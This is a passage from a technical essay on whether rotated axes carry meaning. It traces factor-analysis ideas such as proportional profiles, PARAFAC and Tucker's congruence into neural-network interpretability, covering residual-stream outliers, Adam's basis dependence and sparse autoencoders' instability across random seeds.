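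With only the first condition, the simplicity rules disagree. Varimax happens to give the true axes, quartimax gives a general factor and a contrast, and quartimin puts an axis through each measurement. The general factor has loadings of 2.12 on both measurements and the contrast has loadings of 0.71 and −0.71. Together they reproduce Σ₁ exactly. But as long as these two factors are uncorrelated, they give both measurements the same variance, so they cannot reproduce the second condition, where the variances are 17 and 8.

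The method doesn't require any loadings to be zero, and it works even if the factors are Gaussian, unlike methods that find the axes from the shape of the cloud of scores. But the ratios must be clearly different. In a sample of 400 people, two uncorrelated factors can easily correlate at 0.05 by chance. If that happens in the second condition and the first has no sampling error, the axes turn by about 2° when the ratios are 4 and 1, but by about 23° when they are 1.1 and 1.

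### PARAFAC

Cattell used his principle to rotate a pair of factor analyses. Harshman, at the University of California, Los Angeles, built it into the factor model itself and allowed any number of conditions. He called the procedure PARAFAC, for "parallel factors". The score on measurement i of person j in condition k is

xᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ aᵢᵣbⱼᵣcₖᵣ + eᵢⱼₖ,

where aᵢᵣ is the measurement's loading on factor r, bⱼᵣ is the person's factor score, and cₖᵣ is the strength of the factor in that condition. To fit the model, a program holds two of the three sets of numbers fixed, finds the third by regression, and repeats this for each set in turn until the fit stops improving. There is no separate rotation step, because turning the axes away from the best position makes the fit worse.

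If the same people take part in every condition, their factor scores cancel out of the calculation, as Λᵀ did above, so the factors no longer have to be uncorrelated.

Robert Jennrich, one of the inventors of direct quartimin, proved that the solution is unique if the columns of each of the three tables (a, b and c) are linearly independent. The columns of any second solution that fits equally well must span the same spaces as the original columns, so each new column is a mixture of the original ones. Substituting these mixtures into the model introduces products of different factors that the original solution doesn't contain. These products vanish only if each new column is a multiple of a single original column.

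Harshman and Lundy (1994), in *PARAFAC*, describe a theorem by Joseph Kruskal, from 1977, as the most general. Let k_A be the largest number such that any k_A columns of the first table are linearly independent, and define k_B and k_C in the same way. With R factors, the solution is unique if

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2.

This explains a surprising result from Harshman's tests on artificial data. He had recovered ten factors from eight measurements of eight people in eight conditions, although an ordinary factor analysis of any one condition could find at most eight. Kruskal's condition holds because 8 + 8 + 8 is more than the 22 required for ten factors.

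In another test, three of four factors became stronger in exactly the same proportions across five conditions. The program recovered the fourth factor exactly but returned mixtures of the other three that varied with its starting position. An analyst can therefore see which axes the conditions do not fix, at least when the data contain no errors.

### Checking the factors against amino acids

Chemists adopted PARAFAC more readily than psychologists did, partly because they could assume that true factors existed. Many of them use it to analyse fluorescence. A fluorescent substance absorbs light at some wavelengths and emits it at others. In a dilute mixture, the brightness each substance contributes is proportional to the product of its absorption at the incoming wavelength, its emission at the outgoing wavelength and its concentration. Adding up these products over the substances gives the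 PARAFAC equation, with each substance as a factor. Doubling a substance's concentration doubles the brightness of its whole pattern, which is the proportional change that Cattell had in mind.

In *Simultaneous determination of aromatic amino acids in different systems using three-way calibration* (2014), Kang, Wu and colleagues measured phenylalanine, tyrosine and tryptophan in cell culture and human plasma with this method, even though three unknown substances also fluoresced. Chemists can check a result like this by measuring the spectrum of each pure amino acid and preparing samples with known concentrations. A rotated solution would produce spectra of mixtures. The preferred axes are a discovery here, because each corresponds to a kind of molecule that exists whether or not anyone analyses the data. The assumption of proportionality also has a physical basis, though scattered light can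 violate it.

### Why psychologists seldom used it

Cattell's own procedure, published in 1955, worked only for uncorrelated factors, and its first trial on living subjects went badly. Harshman describes an experiment by Haverland with two groups of rats. Food deprivation varied more in one group and water deprivation more in the other, so hunger and thirst should have been easy to separate. Cattell doubted that proportional profiles had given a meaningful answer, whereas simple structure produced recognisable drives.

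The method also needs covariances, but psychologists usually analyse correlations. Computing correlations rescales every measurement to variance one in each condition, which destroys the proportions. In the example above, the two measurements correlate at 0.80 in the first condition and 0.86 in the second. Using these correlations in the calculation gives the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), a general factor and a contrast. Any two different correlations would give the same eigenvectors, whatever the true loadings.

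A more basic difficulty is that many psychological factors don't change by the same proportion in everyone. Harshman contrasts inflation, which affects every business in an economy, with hostility, which exists separately in each person. When inflation rises, its effects on different businesses rise in proportion, but we have no reason to expect everyone's hostility to double in the same month. Analysts can avoid this problem by fitting the model to the covariances for each condition, which depend only on how much a factor varies across the whole group. But the basic model then requires uncorrelated factors again, which many psychologists find implausible for abilities.

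If the correlations between factors can change freely between conditions, the axes are no longer unique, as William Meredith showed in 1964. In the two-measurement example, the general factor and the contrast fit both conditions perfectly if they are uncorrelated in the first and correlate at 0.6 in the second. In 1972, Harshman proposed a compromise called PARAFAC2, in which the factors may correlate but their correlations must be the same in every condition. More than twenty years later, *Uniqueness Proof for a Family of Models* (Harshman and Lundy, 1996) gave the first general proof that PARAFAC2's axes are unique, given enough variation between conditions. For the broadest model in the paper, the proof requires at least 9 conditions with two factors and 36 with three. Fewer may be enough in practice, but most psychological studies have only one or two.

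Some experiments do suit the method. Harshman and Lundy (1994) reanalysed counts of hand movements that 24 right-handed students made while arranging blocks in seven tasks. One factor consisted mainly of right-hand movements and was fairly strong in every task. The other consisted mainly of left-hand movements and was about twice as strong in spatial tasks as in verbal ones. Harshman and Lundy interpreted the factors as the activity of the left and right halves of the brain. Turning the axes by 45° would instead give one factor for total activity and one for the balance between the hands, much like the general ability and contrast factors in the four mental tests. They rejected this rotation because it was harder to interpret and seemed inconsistent with much of what neuropsychologists knew.

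The evidence for the left-hand factor is weaker than this agreement suggests. Harshman and Lundy split the students into halves in two ways, and the factor appeared in both halves of only one split. They had also dropped a common preprocessing step, subtracting each series' average across tasks, after it led to a complicated solution.

### When the proportions are wrong

A unique answer can still be false. With two conditions and a square Λ, the calculation finds a perfect solution for any two covariance matrices that have inverses, so the fit can't reveal a mistake. Suppose that the two factors in the example keep a variance of one, but their correlation rises from zero to 0.6 in the second condition. Then

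Σ₂ = [[7.4, 7], [7, 7.4]],

and Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ has the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4. The analyst would report a general factor that had become stronger and a contrast that had become weaker. Neither was among the factors that produced the data.

We can check the loadings against a third condition. If they are right, Λ⁻¹Σ₃(Λᵀ)⁻¹ should be diagonal, apart from sampling error, because it is the covariance matrix of the factors in that condition. Off-diagonal entries too large to be sampling error mean that the factors have become correlated or that the axes are wrong.

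When PARAFAC fits raw scores that depart too far from proportionality, it can return what Harshman and Lundy call a degenerate solution, in which two or more factors have strong negative correlations with each other and usually make no sense. Different starting positions reliably lead to the same degenerate solution, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the factors are real. Analysts can usually prevent this by requiring the factors to be uncorrelated in one of the three tables, but the model then fits the data somewhat less well, and the axes depend partly on a restriction the analyst added.

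Another response is to use Ledyard Tucker's more flexible three-way model, which lets every factor for the measurements combine with every factor for the people and every factor for the conditions. A three-way table called the core gives the strength of each combination. This model fits more kinds of data, but its axes can again rotate freely, so analysts look for a rotation that leaves many zeros in the core. Murakami, ten Berge and Kiers (1998), in *A Case of Extreme Simplicity of the Core Matrix*, showed that such zeros can be meaningless. When the three kinds of factor number five, three and two, a rotation can make 24 of the core's 30 entries zero for practically any data.

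### What the method would require of a neural network

To apply Cattell's principle to a network, researchers could record activations from one layer on several kinds of text, such as news, fiction and computer code. They would calculate a separate covariance matrix for each kind, without rescaling the neurons to equal variance within each one. The features would need to have the same directions in every kind of text, but their relative variances would need to differ. For instance, the variance of a semicolon feature, relative to that of a feature for people's names, should be much larger in code than in fiction.

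Networks have some advantages over people for this method. Researchers can record millions of activations, which reduces chance correlations, and they can add as many kinds of text as they like. They could also compare different versions of a network on the same text, such as the versions of Pythia-160M that Gupte and colleagues retrained on the model's own output. But retraining may change the directions of features as well as their strength, in which case the method would compare different axes.

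The features would also have to be uncorrelated within each kind of text, or at least keep the same correlations in all of them. This is a demanding assumption for language. In ordinary text, a feature for "golden retriever" would correlate with one for "dog". In a guide to dog breeds, "dog" might be active almost everywhere, so the correlation would be much weaker. The method could then find the wrong axes, as in the example where the correlation rose to 0.6.

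The eigenvector calculation also cannot find more features than the activation has coordinates, and researchers who train sparse autoencoders expect many more. Using more kinds of text helps, but Kruskal's condition can guarantee unique axes for at most 2d − 2 features when the data are covariance matrices of d coordinates. For 768 coordinates that is 1,534 features, far fewer than the 16,384 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted in their benchmark. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the axes may still be unique with more features.

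If the assumptions held, researchers could find the axes from some kinds of text and test them on others, using the same check as for a third condition. Success on very different kinds of text would be hard to attribute to the researchers' preference for simple descriptions. But the conditions change what the network reads, so the axes might reflect how the texts differ rather than how the network processes them.

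## Whether a neural network's own axes have meaning

A network's activations already have one axis for each unit, and researchers can check these axes before looking for new ones. By 2013, researchers had some reason to hope that many units each represented one recognisable property, because they had found common themes among the images that activated single units most strongly.

### Rotating an image network

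In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether single units are more meaningful than random directions, which are weighted sums of all the units with random weights. They collected the images that gave a unit its highest values and did the same for random directions. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, gave similar results. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units. But they judged the images by eye and reported no counts, and the top images for a direction don't show how it responds to all the others.

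Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. They took a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places and examined a layer with 256 units. Each unit produces a coarse map of where in the image it is active. They compared these maps with images in which people had labelled the pixels with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes:

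1. For each unit, find the value that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection.
2. Enlarge its map to the size of the image and mark the region above that value.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked regions share with the concept by the area that either covers.
4. Call the unit a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio is above 0.04.
5. Count how many different concepts have a detector.

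Then they multiplied the layer's 256 values by a random orthogonal matrix and counted the detected concepts again. The rotated axes detected 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations reduced the number less.

The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it and give exactly the same outputs. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the upper layers from scratch on rotated values. Accuracy reached 51.7%, against 51.9% without the rotation. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of detectors fell in both.

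Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason for the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues. For one rotated direction, the top images looked like a convincing set of heads, but the direction matched the labels across the whole collection less well than the best single unit did. Readable top images are therefore easy to find in almost any direction, but a good match across all the images is harder to find. This evidence is also stronger than the names psychologists give to factors, because people had labelled the images without reference to the units.

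### Why a nonlinearity makes axes special

Unlike the factors of a linear model, the units of many image networks each pass through a rule called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU turns the activation (1, −1) into (1, 0). On axes turned by 45°, the same activation is (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Turning the axes back doesn't recover (1, 0), so a network that applied ReLU on the turned axes would compute something different.

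This is true of every nonlinear rule that treats the units separately and alike. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, states the result for rules that adjust a network's weights, and the same algebra applies to activations. Let φ be the rule for one unit. If it makes no difference whether we rotate two values x and y before or after applying φ, then for every angle θ

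φ(x cos θ + y sin θ) = φ(x) cos θ + φ(y) sin θ.

With θ = 180° this gives φ(−x) = −φ(x), so φ(0) = 0. Setting y = 0 then gives φ(x cos θ) = φ(x) cos θ. Since cos θ can be any number from −1 to 1, and x can be as large as we like, φ must be a straight line through the origin. The axes are therefore free to rotate only if φ is linear. With ReLU, we can still reorder the units, or multiply one unit's output by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, without changing the function the network computes, but a general rotation does change it.

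The nonlinearity makes some axes more useful to the network than others, but it doesn't guarantee that each unit will match a concept. Bau and colleagues found far fewer detectors in a version of AlexNet trained with batch normalization, which standardises each unit's values during training. That version still had its nonlinearity and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (50.5% against 50.0%). They suspected that standardising the values makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training, but did not test this directly.

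### An activation space without built-in axes

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, has a part where this argument does not apply. Each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its result to it. Both steps are linear. If x is the residual stream, a layer reads W₁x and later adds W₂h, where h is the result of its internal calculation and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. Now rotate the residual stream with any orthogonal matrix R, and replace W₁ by W₁Rᵀ and W₂ by RW₂. The layer reads

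W₁Rᵀ(Rx) = W₁x,

which is what it read before, and it adds RW₂h, which is the old result in the new coordinates. This is the same argument as the one with ΛQ and Qᵀf for mental tests. Neurons inside the layer still pass through a nonlinearity, so they have axes of their own, but the residual stream does not.

Transformers normalise the residual stream vector before passing it to a layer. One method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its overall size, which rotation doesn't change. Another common method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average over the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own adjustable scale, so it depends slightly on the axes.

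Researchers therefore expected the residual stream to have no privileged basis, meaning that its coordinates would be arbitrary. But Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it went above 6 or below −6 anywhere in a batch of about 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and found 20 to 60 of them in a typical layer.

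Elhage and colleagues also used a measure that needs no arbitrary threshold. They calculated the kurtosis of the 1,280 activation values for each token and averaged it over many tokens. If a network represents features in random directions, the coordinates of each activation should look like draws from a Gaussian and have a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after they randomly rotated the same activations.

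This statistic is close to quartimax. If the d coordinates of an activation have an average near zero, their kurtosis is

d Σⱼ xⱼ⁴ / (Σⱼ xⱼ²)².

Rotation doesn't change the denominator, so the statistic varies only with quartimax's sum of fourth powers. Dividing by each token's squared length gives all tokens equal weight, just as Kaiser gave mental tests equal weight. Elhage and colleagues found that the statistic was already large on the network's own axes, without searching for a rotation that would make it large. By this criterion, the residual stream has a fairly simple structure before any rotation.

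A single coordinate can produce such a result. If one of 1,280 coordinates is 20 and the rest are Gaussian with variance one, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, changing each by about 0.56, and the kurtosis falls to about 3. If the coordinate is 20 for every token, it carries no information about the text, yet the kurtosis is still about 74. A factor analyst would not notice this coordinate, because factor analysis first subtracts each variable's average.

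### Ruling out the other causes

Elhage and colleagues first suspected LayerNorm. They trained a model with a form of RMSNorm that has a single scale for all coordinates, so the normalization doesn't depend on the axes. The model performed as well as the original, and its kurtosis was, if anything, higher.

Another candidate was rounding. Computers store each coordinate with limited precision, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates. Rotating the trained model's weights changed its error by only a tiny amount, less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. That covers the finished model, but rounding might still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in:

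- **Shared rotation.** Every layer's output goes through the same rotation before it joins the residual stream, and every layer undoes that rotation when it reads. The kurtosis was about 3 in the residual stream but as high as in the original model in the coordinates that the layers used.
- **Independent rotations.** Every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two layers share axes. The kurtosis was about 3 in the residual stream and only slightly raised in the layers' own coordinates.

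Both models performed as well as the original. This was expected of the first model, because its rotations cancel exactly except for rounding. Its results show that the outliers don't depend on how the computer stores the residual stream. The second model is better evidence about the axes, because it could represent the same functions as the original and learned just as well, but its outliers nearly disappeared once its layers no longer shared axes. A transformer therefore doesn't need outliers on particular coordinates to perform well.

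Elhage and colleagues concluded that Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, was the most likely cause. They called this conclusion provisional because they had reached it by ruling out other causes.

### How Adam depends on the axes

An optimizer adjusts a network's weights using the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the network's error rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent subtracts ηg from the weights, where η is a small number called the learning rate. If we describe the weights w in rotated coordinates as Rw, the gradient becomes Rg and the step becomes −ηRg, which is the old step in the new coordinates. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that the whole path of training rotates with the axes, so gradient descent can't favor one set of axes over another.

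Adam adjusts the size of the step separately for each weight:

1. Keep a running average m of the weight's gradient.
2. Keep a running average v of the square of that gradient.
3. Subtract ηm/(√v + ε) from the weight, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

On the first step, after a standard correction to the averages, √v equals the size of m, so every weight moves by about η however large or small its gradient is. If two weights have the gradient (3, 1), gradient descent moves them in the proportion 3 to 1, while Adam moves both equally, along (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45°, the gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41), and Adam moves by equal amounts along the new axes, along (1, −1). In the original coordinates that step is (1.41, 0), so the second weight doesn't move at all. The network and its error are the same in both cases, but Adam takes a different step because we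 described the weights in different coordinates.

Adam depends on the choice of axes because it squares each coordinate of the gradient, and rotating then squaring doesn't give the same result as squaring then rotating. Singh points out that reordering the coordinates or reversing their signs doesn't affect Adam. It therefore treats all the axes alike, but differently from the directions between them.

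Singh demonstrated this by training pairs of small transformers to add numbers. An attention head compares two tokens using the product of two weight matrices, and rotating both matrices together leaves the product unchanged. The networks in each pair differed only by such a rotation, so they gave identical answers at the start, and Singh trained them on the same data in the same order. With Adam, the gap between their outputs after one step was about 10,000 times as large as the gap between two copies that differed by a tiny random change. By the end of training, the matrix products, which started equal, were 56% apart in relative size. With gradient descent, the rotated copies stayed as close as rounding error allowed, and they also stayed together with a version of Adam that uses one shared value of v for all the weights.

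These rotations act inside attention heads instead of on the residual stream, so they don't explain the outliers directly. But they show that Adam's choice of axes affects which solution the network learns, as well as how the activations look. In a separate test of recovering a table of numbers from incomplete measurements, the four optimizers whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes were all more accurate than the five that adjust each coordinate separately. Singh attributes only about 30% of Adam's disadvantage against the shared-v version to its dependence on the axes, and the rest to its unequal step sizes.

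Adam can also benefit from the usual axes. Maes and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, with Adam running in a randomly rotated space that mixed weights from all the layers. Training was 16% slower, and for a vision transformer it was 96% slower. Elhage and colleagues saw no slowdown because they rotated only the residual stream and did not mix the weights of different layers. When Maes and colleagues mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron, training was no slower. Rotations calculated from the gradients made it faster, so the usual axes aren't the best for Adam.

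### Changing the optimizer

Elhage and colleagues had not trained a model with a different optimizer, but Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) did in *From Attention to Activation*, using 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2. They invented OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient with a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates it back. OrthoAdam still adjusts its step sizes as Adam does, but no longer along the axes of the weights. Each set of weights gets its own rotation, so, as in the independent-rotations model, the layers have no common axes for the optimizer to favor. Perplexity in this table measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

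| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which also scales each weight's step separately | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam is a fairer test than gradient descent, which needed much longer training. Models trained with OrthoAdam had the same training time as those trained with Adam and nearly the same perplexity. Changing the axes in which Adam works was enough to remove the outliers.

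All five models also had two design changes, and without them Adam doesn't fully explain the outliers. One change was a normalization step with a single scale. With a separate scale for each coordinate, the kurtosis under OrthoAdam was 381, and with LayerNorm it was 188. Both designs treat the coordinates separately, as Adam does. This is consistent with the results of Elhage and colleagues, who removed the separate scales but kept Adam, since either separate scales or Adam may be enough to produce outliers.

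Kaul and colleagues also changed attention so that a head's weights over the tokens could sum to less than 1. Normally they must sum to 1, and when no token is relevant, most of the weight tends to go to the first token. In longer runs with ordinary attention, OrthoAdam lowered the average kurtosis from about 142 to 20 for later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 for the first token. The first token's outliers therefore seem to have a largely different cause.

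He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found that outliers depend on the optimizer and the design together. They averaged each coordinate's size over many inputs before computing kurtosis, so their baseline is 1 instead of 3. With a standard design, replacing Adam with SOAP lowered the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved perplexity. SOAP applies Adam's rule in a rotated space that it learns during training. A design without the standard normalization layers had a kurtosis of 12.0 with Adam and 1.2 with SOAP. Lower learning rates also reduced the outliers. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) likewise found that higher learning rates made the largest values more extreme relative to typical ones with every optimizer it tested.

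### Rotating a model to compress it

Outliers cause a problem for quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The simplest method sets a step size based on the largest value and rounds every value to a multiple of that step. Four bits allow seven steps on each side of zero. In the example with one coordinate at 20, each step would be about 2.9, and roughly 85% of the other values would round to zero. After a random rotation, the largest value is about 4, so the step is about 0.6 and only about 20% of the values round to zero.

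He and colleagues describe two methods based on this idea. QuaRot uses random Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same absolute value, so they spread an outlier evenly over every coordinate. SpinQuant learns its rotations. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026), the design of a chip for machine translation, shows how to include the rotation in the weights before the model runs. The engineers multiply every matrix that reads the residual stream by the rotation on one side, and every matrix that writes to it by the inverse on the other. The output is the same apart from rounding, and the chip does no extra work.

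The engineer is doing the reverse of varimax, rotating the axes until no value stands out. The model and its rotated copy give the same answers, but only the original has a coordinate with a value of 20. A researcher's interpretation of that coordinate would not apply to the copy, whereas an interpretation of a direction would, because the rotation determines the direction's new coordinates.

Training can also prevent the problem. When Kaul and colleagues used a basic method to compress the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, its perplexity rose from 13.4 to about 3,578. The perplexity of a model trained with OrthoAdam and the modified attention rose only from 13.3 to 13.6.

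### Whether the outliers mean anything

These experiments support the view that an optimizer can make axes statistically special without making them meaningful. Kaul and colleagues add that the same coordinates have outliers whatever the input text, and they suspect that these coordinates don't represent any property of the text. Similarly, He and colleagues found that the layers with the highest kurtosis tended to be those where different inputs had the most similar activations. In the most extreme layer of one model, the kurtosis rose above 1,000 and the average cosine similarity between inputs' activations rose above 0.8. Much of that layer's activation was therefore common to all inputs, as in the example of a coordinate that is always 20.

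A network trained with Adam may still use its outliers, even though the models with independent rotations show that a transformer can perform as well without them. Testing whether an existing model uses an outlier coordinate would require intervening on that coordinate. *S2D* (2026), which proposes another way to reduce outliers, argues that the strongest directions in a model's weights carry meaning and that only their extreme size comes from the optimizer. If so, rotating the residual stream would spread the large values over more coordinates without removing the meaningful direction.

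Some directions in the residual stream have a clear function that doesn't depend on the coordinates. A transformer's final matrix compares the residual stream with one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the tokens that match best. If we rotate the whole model, these directions rotate with it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) objects that researchers have described the residual stream's trained basis only as unusual coordinates, and looks for a functional role in how activations are arranged relative to the direction of the prediction.

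In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) tested what these output directions do in a 12-layer model. Attention combines information from different tokens, and what it adds to the residual stream is nearly perpendicular to the model's final prediction. When Oskin turned the information 10° towards the output directions before attention combined it, the model's error rose 64 times as much as after a 10° turn in a random direction. When each token kept its own turned information instead of mixing it with that of other tokens, the two turns had almost the same effect. This result is better evidence of meaning than high kurtosis because it depends on how the model uses a direction.

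The output directions don't determine the other axes of the residual stream, though. Oskin built 13 different fixed rotations into the middle of the network, and 25 training runs with them reached about the same quality. Training the middle layers to use a random set of axes chosen in advance also did no harm. So an experimenter can set the axes by convention, at least for those layers.

We might therefore expect independently trained models to have unrelated axes. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine versions of the language model Pythia-70m, trained from different random starts. For each pair of models, McCann calculated the rotation that best matched one residual stream to the other, and concluded that it was indistinguishable from a random rotation. One piece of evidence was the rotation's distance from the identity matrix, measured as the square root of the sum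 of the squared differences between their entries. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, this distance should be about √(2 × 512), or 32, and McCann's results agreed to within 0.1%.

But a random reordering of the coordinates would give almost the same distance. On average it leaves one coordinate in place, which makes the distance about √(2 × 511), or 31.97. McCann's other test used the eigenvalues of R, and those of a large random reordering with random sign changes are also spread almost evenly. Adam makes this alternative plausible because it favors the coordinate axes but not any particular order or sign, so two models could have the same kind of outliers on different coordinates. The entries of R would help distinguish the two explanations, because a reordering has one large entry in each row and zeros elsewhere, while a random rotation has many small entries.

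## Sparse autoencoders and features that change with the random seed

A transformer's output directions account for only part of what its residual stream contains, so researchers have to search for other meaningful directions, often with a sparse autoencoder. They can check the result by training a second autoencoder on the same activations with a different random seed. The second autoencoder fails to find many of the first one's directions, although it should find those that belong to the language model.

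### More features than dimensions

Researchers use sparse autoencoders because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose three features share a plane, and their directions are unit vectors 120° apart. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative numbers to zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active, each with a value of 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features appear at half strength. If all three are active with a value of 1, their directions cancel and the activation is zero. Overlapping directions therefore work only if few features are active at once.

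Spaces with more dimensions can hold more directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. In 512 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.035, as Jedryszek and Crook (2026) note in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. So a network could use thousands of directions that barely interfere with one another.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. From an activation h with d coordinates, it calculates F latent values z and a reconstruction ĥ:

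z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ,

averaged over many activations. The sum of the latent values is the L1 penalty, and α determines how much it counts. The columns of W_dec usually have to keep a length of one. Otherwise the autoencoder could double every direction and halve every latent value, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty and simply keeps the k largest latent values.

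### How sparsity selects the axes

Rotating two latents and their directions together leaves the reconstruction unchanged but changes the L1 penalty. If we rotate the code (1, 0) by an angle θ of less than 90°, the penalty rises from 1 to cos θ + sin θ, which is 1.41 at 45°. Even a 1° rotation raises it by about 1.7%.

When both features are active, the same 45° turn lowers the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41, because the code (1, 1) becomes (1.41, 0). If latents could be negative, the turned axes would have a lower average penalty once both features were active in more than about 41% of the inputs that had at least one of them. Most sparse autoencoders rule out negative values, so they can't use this rotation, but the extra diagonal latent that Dalili and Mahdavi described gives the same reduction when both features are active.

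Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with coloured shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. An autoencoder needs only six latents to represent three colours and three shapes, and activates two for each input. With nine latents, it can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, the direction for "blue square" is a diagonal of this kind. The penalty that prevents a rotation therefore also favours latents that combine features.

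When a sparse autoencoder has more latents than dimensions, sparsity has to determine the codes as well as the directions. Varimax selects one of many rotations that fit equally well, and that rotation determines the scores. But in a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents and 768 coordinates, many codes give the same reconstruction even if the directions are fixed. In the example with three directions at 120°, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) produce the same activation.

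It can do both under strong assumptions. Suppose two codes, each with at most K active latents, give the same reconstruction. Their difference v has at most 2K non-zero entries, and W_dec v = 0. If no combination of 2K or fewer directions cancels out, v must be zero, so the codes are the same. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend this reasoning to the directions. They assume that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Any exact dictionary with the same number of directions and the same K must then be the true one. No exact dictionary can have a lower K, and one with fewer directions must use at least 2K of them for some inputs.

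This theorem does not apply to the coloured shapes because each colour or shape is either fully present or absent. Language may also violate the theorem's assumptions, since a text about golden retrievers is always about dogs. The theorem also describes the best possible dictionary, but training may stop at a worse one.

### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so the comparison took three steps:

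1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every latent in one autoencoder and every latent in the other, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights.
2. For each set of weights, find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.
3. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

Two autoencoders trained with different random seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 latents, shared 42% of them. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Training more autoencoders slowly increased the share of latents with a counterpart, but even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others. Using larger dictionaries or having more latents active at once reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

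Many of the unshared latents were easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and was active on short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher with only one of these autoencoders would have no reason to suspect that the legal latent depended on the seed.

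Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences in features between seeds to local optima, which also affect rotation rules such as geomin. Training a large autoencoder many times takes far more compute than repeating a rotation, so researchers often interpret a single run.

### Tucker's coefficient and the 0.7 threshold

The similarity measure in these comparisons is much older than sparse autoencoders. For two columns x and y, it is

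Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σᵢ xᵢ² × Σᵢ yᵢ²).

Psychologists call this Tucker's congruence coefficient. Cyril Burt introduced it in 1948, and Ledyard Tucker popularised it as a way to compare factors from different samples. A widely used standard, based on practitioners' judgements of similarity, treats values from 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and values above 0.95 as a sign that two factors are the same. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes the proposed cut-offs, which range from 0.80 to 0.95, as mostly rules of thumb.

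| Threshold | Largest angle between matched directions | Share of one direction's squared length that the other misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 45.6° | 51% |
| 0.85 | 31.8° | 28% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 10% |

The 0.7 rule is too loose to detect the rotation in the standard example. If we turn two perpendicular latents by 45°, each new direction has a cosine of 0.707 with an old one, so the rule counts both latents as unchanged. Psychologists' standards can fail too. In the four-test example, the loadings on general ability and on the mostly verbal factor have a congruence of 0.87, which would count as fair similarity.

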